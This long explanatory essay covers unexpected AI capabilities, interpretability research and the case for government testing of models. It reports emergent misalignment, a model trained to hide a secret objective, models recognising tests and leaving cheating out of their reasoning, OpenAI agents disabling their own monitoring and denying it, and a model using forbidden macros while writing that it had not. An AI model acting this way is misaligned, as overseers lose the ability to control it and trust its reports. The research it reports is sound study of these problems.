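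The model was PaLM, and its training data did include Bengali. BuzzFeed News reported that the AI researcher Margaret Mitchell had pointed to Google's own PaLM paper, which lists Bengali as 0.026% of the data. PaLM was trained on 780 billion tokens, so if that figure is a share of tokens, it amounts to about 200 million. Google replied that it had never denied training PaLM on Bengali text, and that the surprising part was that PaLM could translate and answer questions in Bengali without being trained to do either.

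This narrower claim is more reasonable, but PaLM's training data also included translations. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2022 that PaLM had never seen matching sentences in Bengali and English. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) searched the training data with software that identifies languages and pairs up sentences with the same meaning. They found 826,933 passages only in Bengali and 43,046 pairs of matching Bengali and English texts. An automatic search makes some mistakes, but nearly all of these pairs would have to be wrong for Pichai's statement to be true.

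To test how much such pairs matter, Briakou and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the passages that contained translations, which made up 0.5% of the data. For translation into English from French, German, Spanish and Italian, removing these passages cut a 1-billion-parameter model's score from 12.5 to 5.1, but an 8-billion-parameter model's score fell only from 24.0 to 22.2. The larger model could learn more from weaker clues, so translations in the data explain only part of the ability. The experiment provides little evidence about Bengali, because models of this size could hardly translate the less common languages at all.

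The same study helps to explain why a little prompting made such a difference. When told to translate into Bengali with the usual English instructions, PaLM answered in Bengali only about two thirds of the time. When the prompt gave each language's name in that language, PaLM answered in Bengali almost every time, and its translation score rose from 27.8 to 43.5. The prompt helped by making clear which language to write in, rather than by teaching the model Bengali.

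GPT-2 had already learned some French from text that slipped through a filter. So by 2023, Google had good reason to expect PaLM, a much larger model trained on more text in other languages, to have some ability to translate, but it was harder to predict how well it would translate Bengali.

### Training on insecure code

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found an unexpected change in models' behaviour rather than their abilities. They fine-tuned models on code with security flaws, and the models also began to give malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. The researchers called this "emergent misalignment", using "emergent" to mean unexpected.

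According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model. It did not appear when Betley and colleagues used secure code, or when they presented the insecure code as educational material. The second comparison suggests that the flawed code alone was not enough to cause the change, and that its apparent purpose also mattered.

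Researchers at OpenAI soon proposed an explanation. Language models learn from their training text to imitate many types of people, or "personas" (OpenAI, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization*, 2025). Fine-tuning on harmful examples may strengthen an unpleasant persona that the model has already learned, which then affects its answers on every subject. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared the internal activity of models before and after such training. They found a pattern they called a "toxic persona" feature, which most strongly controlled the misaligned behaviour and could be used to predict whether a model would show it. They could also reverse the behaviour by training the model on a few hundred harmless examples.

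Later experiments support the main idea. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a small set of internal patterns that were present before fine-tuning. When the researchers removed these patterns from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning, the rate of misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero. When they added the patterns to a model that had not been fine-tuned, its rate of misalignment rose to as much as 45.4%.

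The explanation is incomplete. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that other features weaken during the harmful training, and that strengthening some of them again can correct the model. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that the training may also damage a model's ability to keep personas apart.

It is also unclear where the personas come from. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced the relevant features to web pages about villains, domination and harmful acts. Yet fine-tuning models on those pages did not reliably make them misaligned, while fine-tuning them on artificial questions and answers based on the same material did.

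In this case, a behaviour that surprised researchers became partly predictable within months, but they found the internal explanation only after somebody had noticed the behaviour. A much simpler check, asking the fine-tuned model questions about other subjects, would have revealed it without any knowledge of the cause.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's reports in 2026

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said it had not explicitly trained the model to find and exploit software flaws. It attributed this skill to general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently.

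This statement is about what Anthropic intended, not what it expected. The knowledge needed to find and fix a flaw in a program is also useful for exploiting it, so anyone who trains a model to be a better programmer should expect it to become a better attacker. Models' cyberattack skills had also been improving for more than a year. Mythos Preview exceeded AISI's trend, which is good evidence that its level of skill was hard to forecast. There is much less evidence that the type of skill should have surprised anyone.

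In October 2026, OpenAI reported two cases in which its AI agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*). One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said that this might be a harmless kind of excessive persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

OpenAI built these agents and can study them in ways that outsiders cannot, so its failure to explain their behaviour is good evidence that a developer's understanding has limits. It is weaker evidence that the behaviour cannot be explained, because researchers have had little time to study these cases. The results on insecure code show how much researchers can learn from a few months of experiments.

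### How often developers are surprised

These cases show that developers and researchers are sometimes surprised, but not how often. A company that correctly predicts a model's performance on 99.9% of 10,000 tasks still has ten surprises to report, the same number as a company that checks only 20 tasks and gets half of them wrong. Someone who hears only about the surprises cannot tell which company predicts better.

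The cases that become public are also unrepresentative, because a model that does what its developer expected rarely makes the news. Companies can benefit from dramatic accounts too, since mysterious abilities make a model sound impressive. Mitchell said that belief in "magic" properties served Google's public relations. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told BuzzFeed News that such claims make it harder to write suitable regulation. She argued that they shift responsibility from companies to the systems they build.

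A company may keep quiet about a surprise that is embarrassing or might delay a release, so public reports could also understate the problem. OpenAI's account of agents that weakened its monitoring is hard to dismiss as advertising, because it describes a failure of the company's own controls.

Elicitation studies are better evidence of frequency because they start from a fixed list of tasks. AISI could calculate that about 8% of its cybersecurity tasks needed more than 10 million tokens because it also counted the tasks that needed fewer. To produce a similar figure for surprises, a developer would have to write down predictions for a list of abilities and behaviours before testing a model, then publish every result, including those it predicted correctly.

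## How much developers can see inside their models

Surprises like these would matter less if developers could work out what a finished model can do by examining it. They know its architecture, training code, training data and the value of every weight. They can also stop the model at any step, record every number in it, change one and run it again. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that biologists have never had this much access to a living brain.

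Developers lack an account of which computations in a model produce which behaviour. Nobody can look through GPT-2's parameters and see how it translates French. Sharkey and colleagues, 29 researchers from companies, universities and non-profits, write that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

Under their definition, a plausible explanation of the mechanisms behind a network's decisions counts as understanding only if people can use it to predict the network's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to do something else useful, such as control the network more precisely.

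### Features

As a language model processes a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. Trying to interpret these numbers by finding what makes each neuron respond works badly, because a single neuron usually responds to several unrelated things. The likely reason is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, which researchers call superposition.

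Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to represent three concepts. You can plot the two neurons' values as a point on a sheet of paper and give each concept its own direction from the centre, 120 degrees apart. If one concept is present, the point moves one unit in that direction. To check for a concept, you measure how far the point lies along its direction. The result is 1 for the concept that is present and −0.5 for each of the others, so you can ignore negative values. This works as long as few concepts are present at once. If all three are, their directions cancel out and the point stays at the centre.

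A direction that stands for a concept is called a feature. To find features in real models, researchers train a small additional network called a sparse autoencoder. It approximates each activation h as a sum of directions,

h ≈ b + Σ fᵢ·dᵢ

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ is how strongly that feature is active (zero or more), and b is a constant. Training typically minimises

‖h − (b + Σ fᵢ·dᵢ)‖² + λ·Σ fᵢ

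The first term penalises a poor approximation. The second pushes most of the fᵢ to zero, so that a few features account for each activation. λ sets the balance between the two terms. Researchers don't specify the concepts in advance. They read the passages in which a feature is most active and give it a label, such as "Texas".

### Attribution graphs

A list of features does not explain how a model gets from a question to an answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a copy of the model in which 30 million features replace most of the neurons. The copy's activations differ somewhat from the original's, so the researchers added correction terms, which nobody can interpret. For each prompt, they then calculated how much each active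 feature strengthens or weakens later features and the final answer. They removed the weak links and grouped features with similar meanings to produce what is called an attribution graph.

When asked in one prompt for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". It could have memorised that answer from a similar sentence. In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". The model also used a shortcut, a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin".

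The graph describes the copy, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing activations in the original. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, which they had found using a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the intermediate step.

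### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The same method gave a more surprising result for arithmetic. Anthropic found that the model adds numbers by following two paths at once, rather than by recalling a memorised table of sums or using the method people learn at school. When it adds 36 and 59, features on one path for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. On the other path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for a sum ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer.

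The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. But the graph for the answer 95 contained the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do arithmetic separately, as training adjusted its weights. A developer therefore cannot find out how a model works just by asking it.

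The last-digit feature was also active in texts that don't look like arithmetic, including a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's founding ends in 9, so volume 36 came out in a year ending in 5, and the model correctly predicted 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for two numbers that both end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as their account implied. They had used a mechanism from one setting to predict an effect in another, which comes close to the standard that Sharkey and colleagues set.

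Goodfire, an interpretability company, later described a model that adds in a related way, by computing several remainders in parallel. To add 6 and 8, for example, it adds their remainders after division by 5 (1 + 3 = 4) and after division by 10 (6 + 8 = 14, which leaves 4). This method resembles the rotations that Nanda and colleagues found in a tiny network trained only on addition.

### How often the method works

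Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even there the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

The copy reuses the original model's attention patterns unchanged, so the graphs do not explain why the model draws on one earlier word and not another. Lindsey and colleagues found that this hid a key step in one of their own examples, naming the opposite of "small". This gap is especially relevant to unexpected capabilities because changes in attention made abilities appear suddenly in the experiments by Baherwani and colleagues.

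The work is also slow. According to Anthropic, a person needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of only tens of words. In AISI's tests, a single attempt at a task can use millions of tokens.

The method's results are hard to interpret when it finds nothing. The researchers had expected to show that Claude does not plan its rhymes, but in about half of the poems they examined, they found features for a rhyming word active before the model had begun the line. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the tool may have missed the plan. Like ordinary tests, the method can miss a problem that exists, so Lindsey and colleagues consider a failure to find one only very modest evidence that the model is safe.

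### Comparing sparse autoencoders with simpler tools

An interpretability tool can produce fascinating examples and still be less useful than something cheaper. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on a practical task, detecting whether a user is asking a model for help with something harmful. They compared sparse autoencoders with a linear probe, which calculates

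P(harmful) = σ(w·h + v)

from an activation h, where σ is the S-shaped curve used in the forecasting formulas above. Researchers fit w and v to prompts that they have already labelled as harmful or harmless. A probe also finds a direction in the activations, but only for a concept that somebody has chosen in advance.

The team used Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, and trained the detectors on about 4,000 prompts. The important test used 3,850 prompts from other sources, with disguises that were absent from the training prompts. Some harmful requests included text meant to bypass the model's safeguards, and some harmless ones looked harmful, such as a request to put a dangerous-sounding sentence into capitals.

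The linear probe was almost perfect, even on the new prompts. A detector based on a single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training data. One that combined about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on the new ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. A probe trained on the autoencoder's approximation of each activation also did worse than one trained on the activation itself, so the autoencoder probably lost relevant information.

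The autoencoder was useful in one respect, which was revealing accidental differences in format between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as a closing bracket, that a detector could have learned instead of harmfulness. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similar results with simpler methods when looking for such flaws. In a test on artificial data whose true features were known, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features.

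Smith and colleagues made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though they did not consider the tool useless. Their result is encouraging for monitoring, because linear probes take little compute. But probes need labelled examples, and a developer can't label examples of an ability that nobody has thought of. The result is therefore less encouraging for finding unexpected capabilities, the task for which sparse autoencoders seemed most promising.

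### An auditing game

Marks and colleagues (2025) describe a harder test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to have a secret aim and asked other researchers to find it. The aim concerned reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), Marks's team first trained the model on invented documents about a University of Oxford study. The study supposedly listed 52 biases shared by all reward models, including a preference for recipes with chocolate and an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. The team then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

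Four teams investigated the model without knowing its aim. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the aim, using sparse autoencoders, searching the training data and questioning the model. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and it did not find the aim.

One team is too few to show that outsiders with this limited access would usually fail. The result also doesn't show how much the weights helped and how much the training data did. Later experiments suggest that the data mattered a lot. AI agents playing the same game could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the model's own training data, but failed with one trained on data that left out the invented documents.

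### Turning activations into text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, wanted a tool that did not depend on the training data. They trained one copy of a model to turn an activation into a short written description, and a second copy to turn the description back into an activation. If the second copy can rebuild the original activation accurately, the description must contain much of the information in it. They measure this as

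share recovered = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h is the original activation, ĥ is the rebuilt one and h̄ is the average activation. A share of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. Their finished systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The researchers then had AI agents play the auditing game again. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the work, reports that agents with the new tool but no access to the training data found the hidden aim 12% to 15% of the time. Without the tool, they found it less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. This is a clear improvement, but the agents still failed in most attempts, even though somebody had deliberately given the model an aim to find. When the researchers let the agents search the data that contained the invented documents, the agents often searched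 for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. The new tool did not help in that setting.

### Audits of new models in 2026

Anthropic also used these descriptions to check new models before release. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered prompts written entirely in English in Russian or another language. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, as if the model had concluded that the user was really a Russian speaker. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and later found examples like that in the data. Looking inside the model led them to correctly predict a flaw in the training data that nobody had checked for, although they already knew about the odd behaviour.

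Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes a second case. During training, the model was told not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it had not. The descriptions of its activations referred to misleading a grader, but its written output did not mention this.

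The descriptions also suggest that models often recognise tests without mentioning it. Anthropic found signs of this on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions. It found them in less than 1% of real conversations that users had allowed it to study.

The percentages depend on the method. The researchers took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if the description of even one token mentioned a test. If one description in a thousand were a false alarm, this method would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts. The comparisons between transcripts are more convincing. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made the prompts of eleven tests more realistic, the measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven.

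A more basic problem is that the tool's descriptions sometimes include made-up details. In one case, it described a phrase about a white jacket that was not in the text. Readers can catch that kind of error by checking the text, but they cannot check a claim about the model's reasoning in the same way. The researchers trust general themes more than details, especially themes that recur over several tokens, and they look for independent evidence. The tool also generates hundreds of tokens for each activation it describes, so using it to monitor everything a model does would take too much computation.

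### Written reasoning

Reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers takes much less work than analysing its activations, but it is useful only if the text reflects what determined the answer, which it sometimes does. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for the square root of 0.64, Anthropic found features for the intermediate step that the model had written down. When it was asked for the cosine of a large number, its written reasoning described a calculation, but the researchers could find no trace of it. If the prompt suggested an answer, the model sometimes worked backwards from that answer to produce steps that led to it.

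In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how often models' stated reasoning leaves out something that influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a suggested answer. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had probably influenced it, so honest reasoning should mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model, 39% of the time. Explanations that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length and detail are poor reasons to trust an explanation. The researchers also trained models on tasks where a hint let them cheat. The models learned to use the hint but mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

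These rates differ a lot between models. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 open models 498 questions with the same six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, about 29% of the attempts that included one. Individual models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of those cases, and a model's training method and family predicted its rate better than its size did. When the hint was an answer suggested by a user, the models acknowledged it 53.9% of the time.

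Part of this variation comes from the measurement. To decide whether a text acknowledges a hint, researchers need a rule or another model as a judge, and three such methods gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same cases. The rate also depends on which text they read. Using a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers, so someone who sees only the final answers would miss most of them. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines this gap.

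One objection to all of these studies is that a model can reason honestly without mentioning a hint. A suggested answer might lead it to reconsider an option and then find good reasons for choosing it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) makes a similar argument, and warns that a model may also mention a hint that did not affect its reasoning, so checking for mentions can mislead in both directions. Its experiments used small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

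A model's reasoning can be incomplete and still be useful for safety monitoring, as long as it reveals dangerous behaviour often enough for someone to catch it. In a study by Cornish and Rogers that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. That bias would help a monitor, but the study covered only one model on 445 logic puzzles.

Training can also make a model's written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that put pressure on the model's written reasoning. During that run, the share of cheating that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

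### What researchers say

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that developers' lack of understanding of their own models is essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. He also set Anthropic the goal of making interpretability able to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. His admission of ignorance deserves some weight because his company sells these models. Anthropic also invests heavily in interpretability, which is a reason to give less weight to his optimism about a solution.

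The review by Sharkey and colleagues is broader, with contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many universities, though not all of them necessarily agree with everything in it. It lists predicting how a model will behave in new situations and predicting which abilities it will gain during training as unsolved tasks. Both bear directly on unexpected capabilities. Smith and colleagues are more pessimistic about the main tool, sparse autoencoders. They doubt it will transform the field soon and think it may never do so.

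Many other researchers share these doubts. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues (2024) asked researchers who had published at leading AI conferences how likely it was that users of typical advanced systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. Only about 20% put the chance above 50%. The survey measured expectations in 2023, before most of the work described here, so the experiments are better evidence of what developers can see now.

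Those experiments show that researchers can explain some behaviours in detail, change them in predictable ways, and sometimes trace an odd behaviour to its cause. None of the researchers examined a model, predicted a dangerous ability that nobody had tested for, and then confirmed it with a test.

### The comparison with medicine and engineering

Gaps in interpretability are not in themselves a reason to keep a model off the market, because people can use something safely without fully understanding it. Aspirin had been on sale for more than 70 years before the pharmacologist John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain. Engineers built steam engines for over a century before physicists worked out the laws of thermodynamics.

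When doctors cannot explain how a drug works, they rely on trials, and in many countries a regulator reviews the results before anyone can sell the drug. The comparison with drugs therefore supports testing AI models, and perhaps official testing too.

Doctors also learn more about a drug from trials than developers learn about a model from tests. Every aspirin tablet contains the same compound, so results from decades ago still apply. Developers replace their models every few months, and even one model's abilities depend on how people use it. A drug trial usually covers one illness and a few doses, but tests of a general-purpose model would have to cover many different uses.

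Knowing how a model reaches its answers is most useful when the model is used in conditions that its tests didn't cover. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identified fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Such a model could score well on a test of anglers' photographs but fail on pictures of fish in the water. Someone who knew that it relied partly on fingers could have predicted that failure without testing the model on underwater pictures.

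## The argument for measurement by governments

Ignorance about a technology can be a reason for official testing. Drug regulators review trials of medicines that nobody fully understands, and governments could test AI models for similar reasons. Ignorance can also be a reason to halt a technology, to fund more research, or to make companies pay for the harm it causes. Even if testing is the right response, companies could do it themselves. Advocates of government measurement have given several answers to these objections since 2021, and not all of them depend on unexpected capabilities.

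### How the argument developed

Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, argued that governments know too little about AI, and learn too slowly, to govern it well. Jess Whittlestone was a researcher at Cambridge, and Jack Clark worked at Anthropic, which he had co-founded. They pointed out that governments use inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic data to plan roads, but had no such system for AI and relied on convening experts. They proposed that governments repeatedly measure what AI systems can do and how people use them, to see what changes. A government might then notice that AI tools for cyberattacks were improving faster than tools for defence, and put more money into defence.

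Whittlestone and Clark made this argument without relying on abilities being unpredictable. They thought governments could have foreseen deepfakes and facial recognition, because researchers had been publishing their progress for years. They also cited scaling laws as a sign that future progress is partly predictable. If abilities appeared suddenly, following published research would give governments much less warning, which would weaken this part of their case.

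Clark put more weight on unpredictability in a speech to the UN Security Council in July 2023, published as *AI Safety and Corporate Power*. He compared AI development to "building engines without understanding the science of combustion". He said people would find uses developers had not anticipated, and systems might show problems nobody had noticed in the laboratory. He concluded that governments should invest in better tests, because regulators cannot hold companies to account without them.

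Engineers learned what early engines could do by running them. The comparison is therefore a good reason to test AI models, but it doesn't show who should test them. Clark's argument for involving governments was mainly about power. A few companies were building something that could replace human labour, and they knew more about it than the governments they dealt with.

In November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023). They wrote that the capabilities behind the main risks are "not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict". The word "therefore" is too strong, because OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss without understanding how the model worked.

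The countries gave developers a particularly strong responsibility for safety, including safety testing. Their own agenda included evaluation metrics, testing tools and more public-sector expertise, but they did not promise to test any particular model. At a session on testing the next day, some of the same governments and ten companies recognised the importance of working together, according to the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023).

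The White House made a similar argument in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 (archived in the policy database AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan*). It said that experts often cannot explain why a model produced a given output, which makes the model hard to predict and therefore hard to use in defence. It concluded that the government should fund research on interpretability, control and robustness.

The plan also called for tests of frontier models, for two other reasons: they may help people carry out cyberattacks or build weapons, and American models show what the country's adversaries are likely to have soon. The White House gave the lead to CAISI, the testing centre within the federal standards agency NIST. The same plan set out to remove regulations on AI, so even a government that opposes most AI rules can favour measurement.

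Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, but they describe an "evidence dilemma": governments that act early may choose ineffective or harmful policies, while waiting for good evidence may leave people unprotected. Measurement could ease this dilemma by producing evidence sooner. Bengio and colleagues also point out that even if scientists came to understand models fully, companies would still have information that governments lack.

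### Which versions need sudden jumps

These texts contain several arguments that need different evidence. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) attributes the most demanding one to the journalist Derek Thompson. He argues that AI has emergent risks unknown even to its developers, and that this justifies stopping companies from selling models that are too dangerous.

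| Argument | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Governments should measure AI because companies know more about it than they do | Neither sudden jumps nor unforeseen abilities |
| Somebody should search finished models for abilities that the developer missed | Unforeseen abilities, which may have developed gradually |
| Somebody should test every new model, because results for the last one are soon out of date | Large differences between successive models, from jumps or from fast, steady progress |
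| Governments should restrict models before anyone has shown that they are dangerous | Dangerous abilities that could arrive too quickly for people to prepare |

There is good evidence for searching models for unexpected abilities and behaviour, since developers and users keep finding ones that nobody had predicted. There is also good evidence for frequent testing in cybersecurity, where two new models exceeded AISI's revised trend within months. Restricting models in advance would require much more evidence, because even a real jump in a test score would not show that the new ability was dangerous or that defenders had no time to respond.

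### Gradual progress

The AI researcher Andrew Ng thinks fears of sudden danger are misplaced. In *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI's Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*, he cites Schaeffer and colleagues' work on scoring rules and argues that AI's abilities, including any ability to deceive, will grow gradually. He is confident that people will have plenty of time to spot problems, as long as they keep monitoring and "red-teaming" models, which means deliberately attacking or misusing them to find their faults.

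Ng's conclusion therefore depends on measurement, as one of his own examples shows. The public was surprised when the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, although computers had been getting better at Go for years. A government that doesn't follow AI research is in the same position as the public was.

His claim of "plenty of time" is harder to defend, because gradual progress can still be fast. By AISI's estimates, the length of cyberattack tasks that models can complete doubles within months, while major laws typically take years to pass, as Bengio and colleagues note. Ng also expected people to see deception coming well in advance. By 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both reported models that misrepresented their own actions. The companies did catch these cases, which supports Ng's advice to keep watching more than it supports his confidence.

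If every jump were an artefact of the scoring rule, the case for restricting models in advance would be much weaker. The argument that companies know more than governments about their models would be unaffected. The case for regular testing might even be stronger, because a smooth rise in partial scores gives early warning only if somebody records those scores.

### Measurement compared with a halt

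A simple calculation shows when testing is better than a halt. Suppose that a dangerous model would cause harm worth $100 billion if released, and that blocking any model costs $20 billion in lost benefits. A free test catches 80% of dangerous models and never fails a safe one. The average costs, in billions of dollars, depend on how likely the model was to be dangerous in the first place:

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Release it untested | Block it untested | Test it and block it only if it fails |
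|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 20 | 3.6 |
| 50% | 50 | 20 | 18 |
| 60% | 60 | 20 | 21.6 |

The test is very valuable if a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous before testing, but useless if that chance is 60%, because a model that passes would still have a 23% chance of being dangerous and the government should block it whatever the result. So people who think that disaster is likely, or that tests are poor, can reasonably prefer a halt. Those who choose measurement assume that most models are safe enough to release and that tests catch most of the others.

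The assumption about tests is open to doubt. *AI governance challenges part 1*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, starts from unexpected capabilities and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It argues that governments should not rely on testing alone, because tests cannot cover all of a model's abilities if nobody knows the full list. Its example is a model that tells no lies in a hundred tests. A model that lied in 3% of such situations would still have about a 5% chance of passing all hundred.

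Even a government that halted development would need tests. People keep finding new abilities in models that developers have already released, and the government would need some way to decide when to end the halt.

### Liability, licensing and other policies

The Centre for Future Generations suggests liability as one alternative. If companies had to pay for the harm their models cause, they would have a reason to test the models themselves, and governments would not need laboratories. But Bengio and colleagues note that it is often hard to trace harm to a particular design choice, and that responsibility may be split between the developer, the company that built an application, and the user. Unforeseen abilities make liability harder to establish, because negligence usually depends on whether the company could have foreseen the harm. Measurement can make liability work better, because a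 public test result would make it difficult for a company to deny that the harm was foreseeable.

To license AI models, a regulator needs some kind of measurement to decide which models require a licence and which should get one. One shortcut is to go by the computing power used in training. An executive order by President Biden, which President Trump later rescinded, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Such thresholds are easy to apply, but they don't account for improvements from the extra computing power that models now use while answering.

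A cheaper way for governments to get information is to make companies disclose what they know. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose that developers tell governments about current and planned training runs, the results of safety tests, and accidents and near misses. Other developers would also receive the safety information, but only if they contributed their own. Several members of the team worked at Google DeepMind.

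Disclosure would help governments learn what companies know, but a company cannot report an ability it has not noticed. Governments would also still need to build expertise. Kolt and colleagues say that the officials who receive these reports need technical competence, strong information security, the resources and authority to act, and independence. A testing agency needs much the same. Testers could also use the reports to decide where to look.

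The White House proposes basic research to address the poor understanding of AI models, and this research may eventually reduce the need for tests. Until then, governments can both fund the research and test the models.

Kapoor and Narayanan prefer "resilience", meaning making society better able to withstand attacks, whoever carries them out. Examples include security testing for hospitals and power grids, and better screening of orders for synthetic biology. They point out that software for finding security flaws has outperformed people for years, and that defenders made good use of it even though attackers could download it too. Restrictions on AI would need constant tightening, because other developers soon catch up. Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) that models anyone can download trail the best closed ones by six to seven months in cyber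 capabilities.

Kapoor and Narayanan consider pre-release testing a fairly mild step that could give defenders more time to prepare. A hospital can use a few months' notice to prepare for a new kind of attack only if someone has found out that the attack is possible. Resilience is an alternative to restricting models, but it works better when someone measures what the models can do.

### Why governments should do the measuring

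The usual argument against leaving tests to developers is that they are not independent. A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. In *AI safety is not a model property* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), Narayanan and Kapoor add that companies have a reason to avoid thorough tests. If a developer built the best possible test of hacking ability, it might learn that its model can help hackers and that it has no way to prevent this. It would then have to withhold the model or release it knowing the risk. Whittlestone and Clark also warned that without government involvement, industry could end up setting the standards for judging its own products.

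These reasons support outside testing, but the testers could be private. Whittlestone and Clark predicted that if governments did nothing, companies would fund evaluators that served commercial interests. That is a risk, but governments have interests too. The Action Plan gives CAISI the job of testing American models for dangers, but it also aims to export American AI to allies. A finding that a leading American model was unsafe would be awkward for the government promoting it.

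In *Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2025) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that some public tests made an updated model from the Chinese company DeepSeek look close to the frontier. Anthropic's unpublished tests put it well behind. In one test, which involved speeding up the training of another AI model, the DeepSeek model achieved a median improvement of 8.5%, compared with 200% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Clark concluded that some tests should stay secret so that developers cannot train their models to pass them.

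The results may well be right. But Anthropic was evaluating a competitor with tests that the public could not inspect, and it reported the results in testimony that also asked for tighter controls on chip exports to China. A government laboratory could also keep its tests secret, but it would not be selling a competing product.

Classified knowledge is a stronger reason for governments to do the measuring. To judge whether a model's advice would help somebody build a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know which details are correct and which of them are hard to get. Officials cannot share that knowledge freely with companies. Clark said that Anthropic's voluntary agreement with NIST gave the company access to specialised government expertise on threats and gave the government an early view of new models. This reason applies to weapons and some cyberattacks, but much less to medical advice or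 discrimination, where universities and hospitals may know more than a security agency.

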